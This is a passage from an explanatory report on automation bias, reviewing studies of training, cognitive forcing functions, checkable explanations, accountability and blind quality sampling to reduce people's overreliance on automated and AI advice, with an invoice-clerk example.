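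Evidence is mixed on whether telling people about automation bias reduces it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. In a study of two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Both findings can be right if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. The crews also made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Two people who check separately might do better, since neither would know what the other had accepted.

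### Deciding before the advice appears

Designers can also hold back the machine's answer until people have thought about the question. Psychologists call such interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*. In one version, a person records her own answer before seeing the machine's, and can then change hers. Her first answer is independent of the machine's, and if the two differ, she has a reason to look again.

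Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs online. They analysed the answers of 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to remove from a photographed meal to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but picked the wrong ingredient to remove on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. With the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient:

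| Percentage correct | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

The forcing designs recovered 19 of the 41 points that people lost when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, presumably because people also rejected more good suggestions. That fall could be due to chance. If it is real, and both effects stayed the same size with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong on fewer than about one question in five.

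The results for the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the forcing designs, but they liked and trusted these designs least and found them more complex. Liking and trust fell significantly only among people who enjoy demanding mental work, and these people also seemed to gain the most. With forcing, they chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement on 11% of the questions the AI got wrong, instead of 2%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs may widen the gap between the two groups. But the groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 points) on the simpler measure of removing the right ingredient.

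Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 invoices would add 100 minutes to the clerk's day, as much time as it would take to compare every record with the original. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective designs for the small share of decisions in which they are likely to help. For the clerk, these might be decisions about unusually large payments.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a less encouraging experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

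Language models present a further difficulty because their answers can be long. A person can pick an ingredient before seeing the AI's choice, but if she has to write a report before reading the AI's version, she no longer needs the AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a less demanding measure in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants used AI for writing tasks, and three of the four groups had to answer questions about the AI's plan before reviewing its draft. One group looked for unstated assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both.

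The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a firm that went by users' preferences might have picked the weaker design. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking none. However, participants were examining a plan the AI had already made, so the study did not test whether it helps people to decide before seeing the AI's plan.

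*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models, cites a study of three designs meant to help people catch *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. The designs, called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate", pushed people to consider their own decision first. The paper also cites the study as evidence that forcing people to do this can make automation bias worse. The evidence on language models is therefore mixed, and it does not yet justify forcing people to answer first as a general rule.

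### Explanations that are cheap to check

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will notice bad reasoning. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent, and so accept a wrong answer more readily.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. It concludes that explanations can make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or even too simple may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that encourage people to check for themselves.

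Their review treats complacency and automation bias as the same thing, so its conclusions do not show whether an explanation makes people check more often or judge better when they check. It also selected studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, so it is less likely to include cases in which an explanation might persuade people to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected.

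In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog*. Suppose a program classifies 8,633 as not prime. Testing this by hand could take several minutes, but if the program also shows that 89 × 97 = 8,633, a person can check the answer in seconds. If it adds only that its method is 99% accurate, the person still has to look for the factors or trust the program.

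Checking also has to take less time than people would lose, on average, by accepting the answer unchecked. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and a wrong answer wastes an hour. Accepting it loses six minutes on average, and solving the problem alone takes ten, so the person accepts. Checking an explanation for eight minutes is faster than solving the problem, but it still takes longer than the six minutes lost by accepting. A check that catches every error and takes two minutes is worth doing because it takes less time than either alternative.

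*AI Watchdog* cites research in which showing people part of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution worked better. In another study, people could verify an AI's data analysis more easily when the system split it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. Hoc and Debernard proposed delegating a function instead of a whole task, which may have a similar benefit because the person already knows what the answer is for.

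Explanations do little to reduce errors when an answer is hard to check. A recruiter, for example, cannot verify a prediction of how an applicant will perform, however clearly the software explains it. Explanations also do little about omission errors, because when a system overlooks a problem, it produces no warning that could be explained.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Another approach is to give people a stronger reason to check. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile for the firm when the error rate was above 0.25%, but the clerk bore only a tenth of the loss, so it was worthwhile for her only above 2.5%. If she had to explain each wrong payment to her manager, and this felt as bad as losing £500, her threshold would fall to 0.5%.

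Whether accountability reduces errors depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A clerk who is accountable only for the number of invoices she processes has, if anything, a reason to check them less.

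*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots accountable in a simulator, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' safety at work, so the experiment may not have made them feel much more accountable. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

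Accountability adds time spent checking, and people who feel responsible may also overrule good advice. Like a legal duty of oversight, accountability achieves little if the employer doesn't allow enough time to check.

### Measuring quality independently

A firm cannot tell from the clerk's own records whether one of these measures worked, because she does not know which errors she missed.

One solution is for the firm to draw 200 paid invoices at random each month and have someone type them from the paper without seeing the software's entries, because a person who has just seen 1,370 on the screen may read faint print as 1,370. The firm can compare these blind entries with what the software entered and what the clerk approved, and check the paper again wherever they differ. It then knows how often the software was wrong, how many errors the clerk corrected and how many correct entries she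 changed to wrong ones, and it will also find the blank delivery dates.

The firm should report results separately for the invoices the software got right and those it got wrong. Skitka's experiment with students shows why. The automated monitor raised their overall average, but the separate figures differ sharply:

| Average number of events | With monitor | Without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the monitor handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
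| Noticed, of the six events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Separate figures require a larger sample. If the software misreads 3% of invoices, a sample of 200 contains only about six errors. If the clerk caught four of them, her true rate of catching errors could be from 22% to 96%. To see 50 errors, the firm would need nearly 1,700 invoices, which would take about 56 hours to type at two minutes each. It would be quicker to plant known errors among her records and remove any she misses before the firm pays. This would also give her practice at finding errors, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

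The firm could also keep a fixed set of invoices with agreed answers and run it through every new version of the software. Because the answers stay the same, people's falling expectations can't raise the score. But the set becomes outdated as suppliers change their layouts, so the firm would still need the random sample.

Before buying the software, the firm should write down which fields must be filled in, how many errors it will tolerate, and who may change these rules. A blank delivery date then counts as an error until someone openly decides that nobody needs the date. Fixed rules can keep outdated requirements in place, but a yearly review could remove them with little effort.

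Gaube and colleagues likewise include thresholds set in advance among the standards overseers can use to monitor a system. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits decisions while safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance. The Swedish mammography trial set a limit on extra interval cancers in advance, showing that such a standard is practical in real work.

That trial tested AI-supported screening, though, not whether measuring quality reduces errors. The case for blind samples and fixed criteria rests mainly on the reasoning that a firm cannot correct errors it does not see. None of the studies discussed here compares similar workplaces with and without such measurement. The experiments on training, forcing and accountability mostly took place in simulators or online and lasted minutes or hours. They cannot show whether a clerk would still be checking a year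 later, or would have learned to type any number just to make the software's answer appear.

A firm with many offices could test whether a measure reduces errors by introducing it in half of them, chosen at random. It would need to draw blind samples in every office, since an office that never looks for missed errors will appear to have none.
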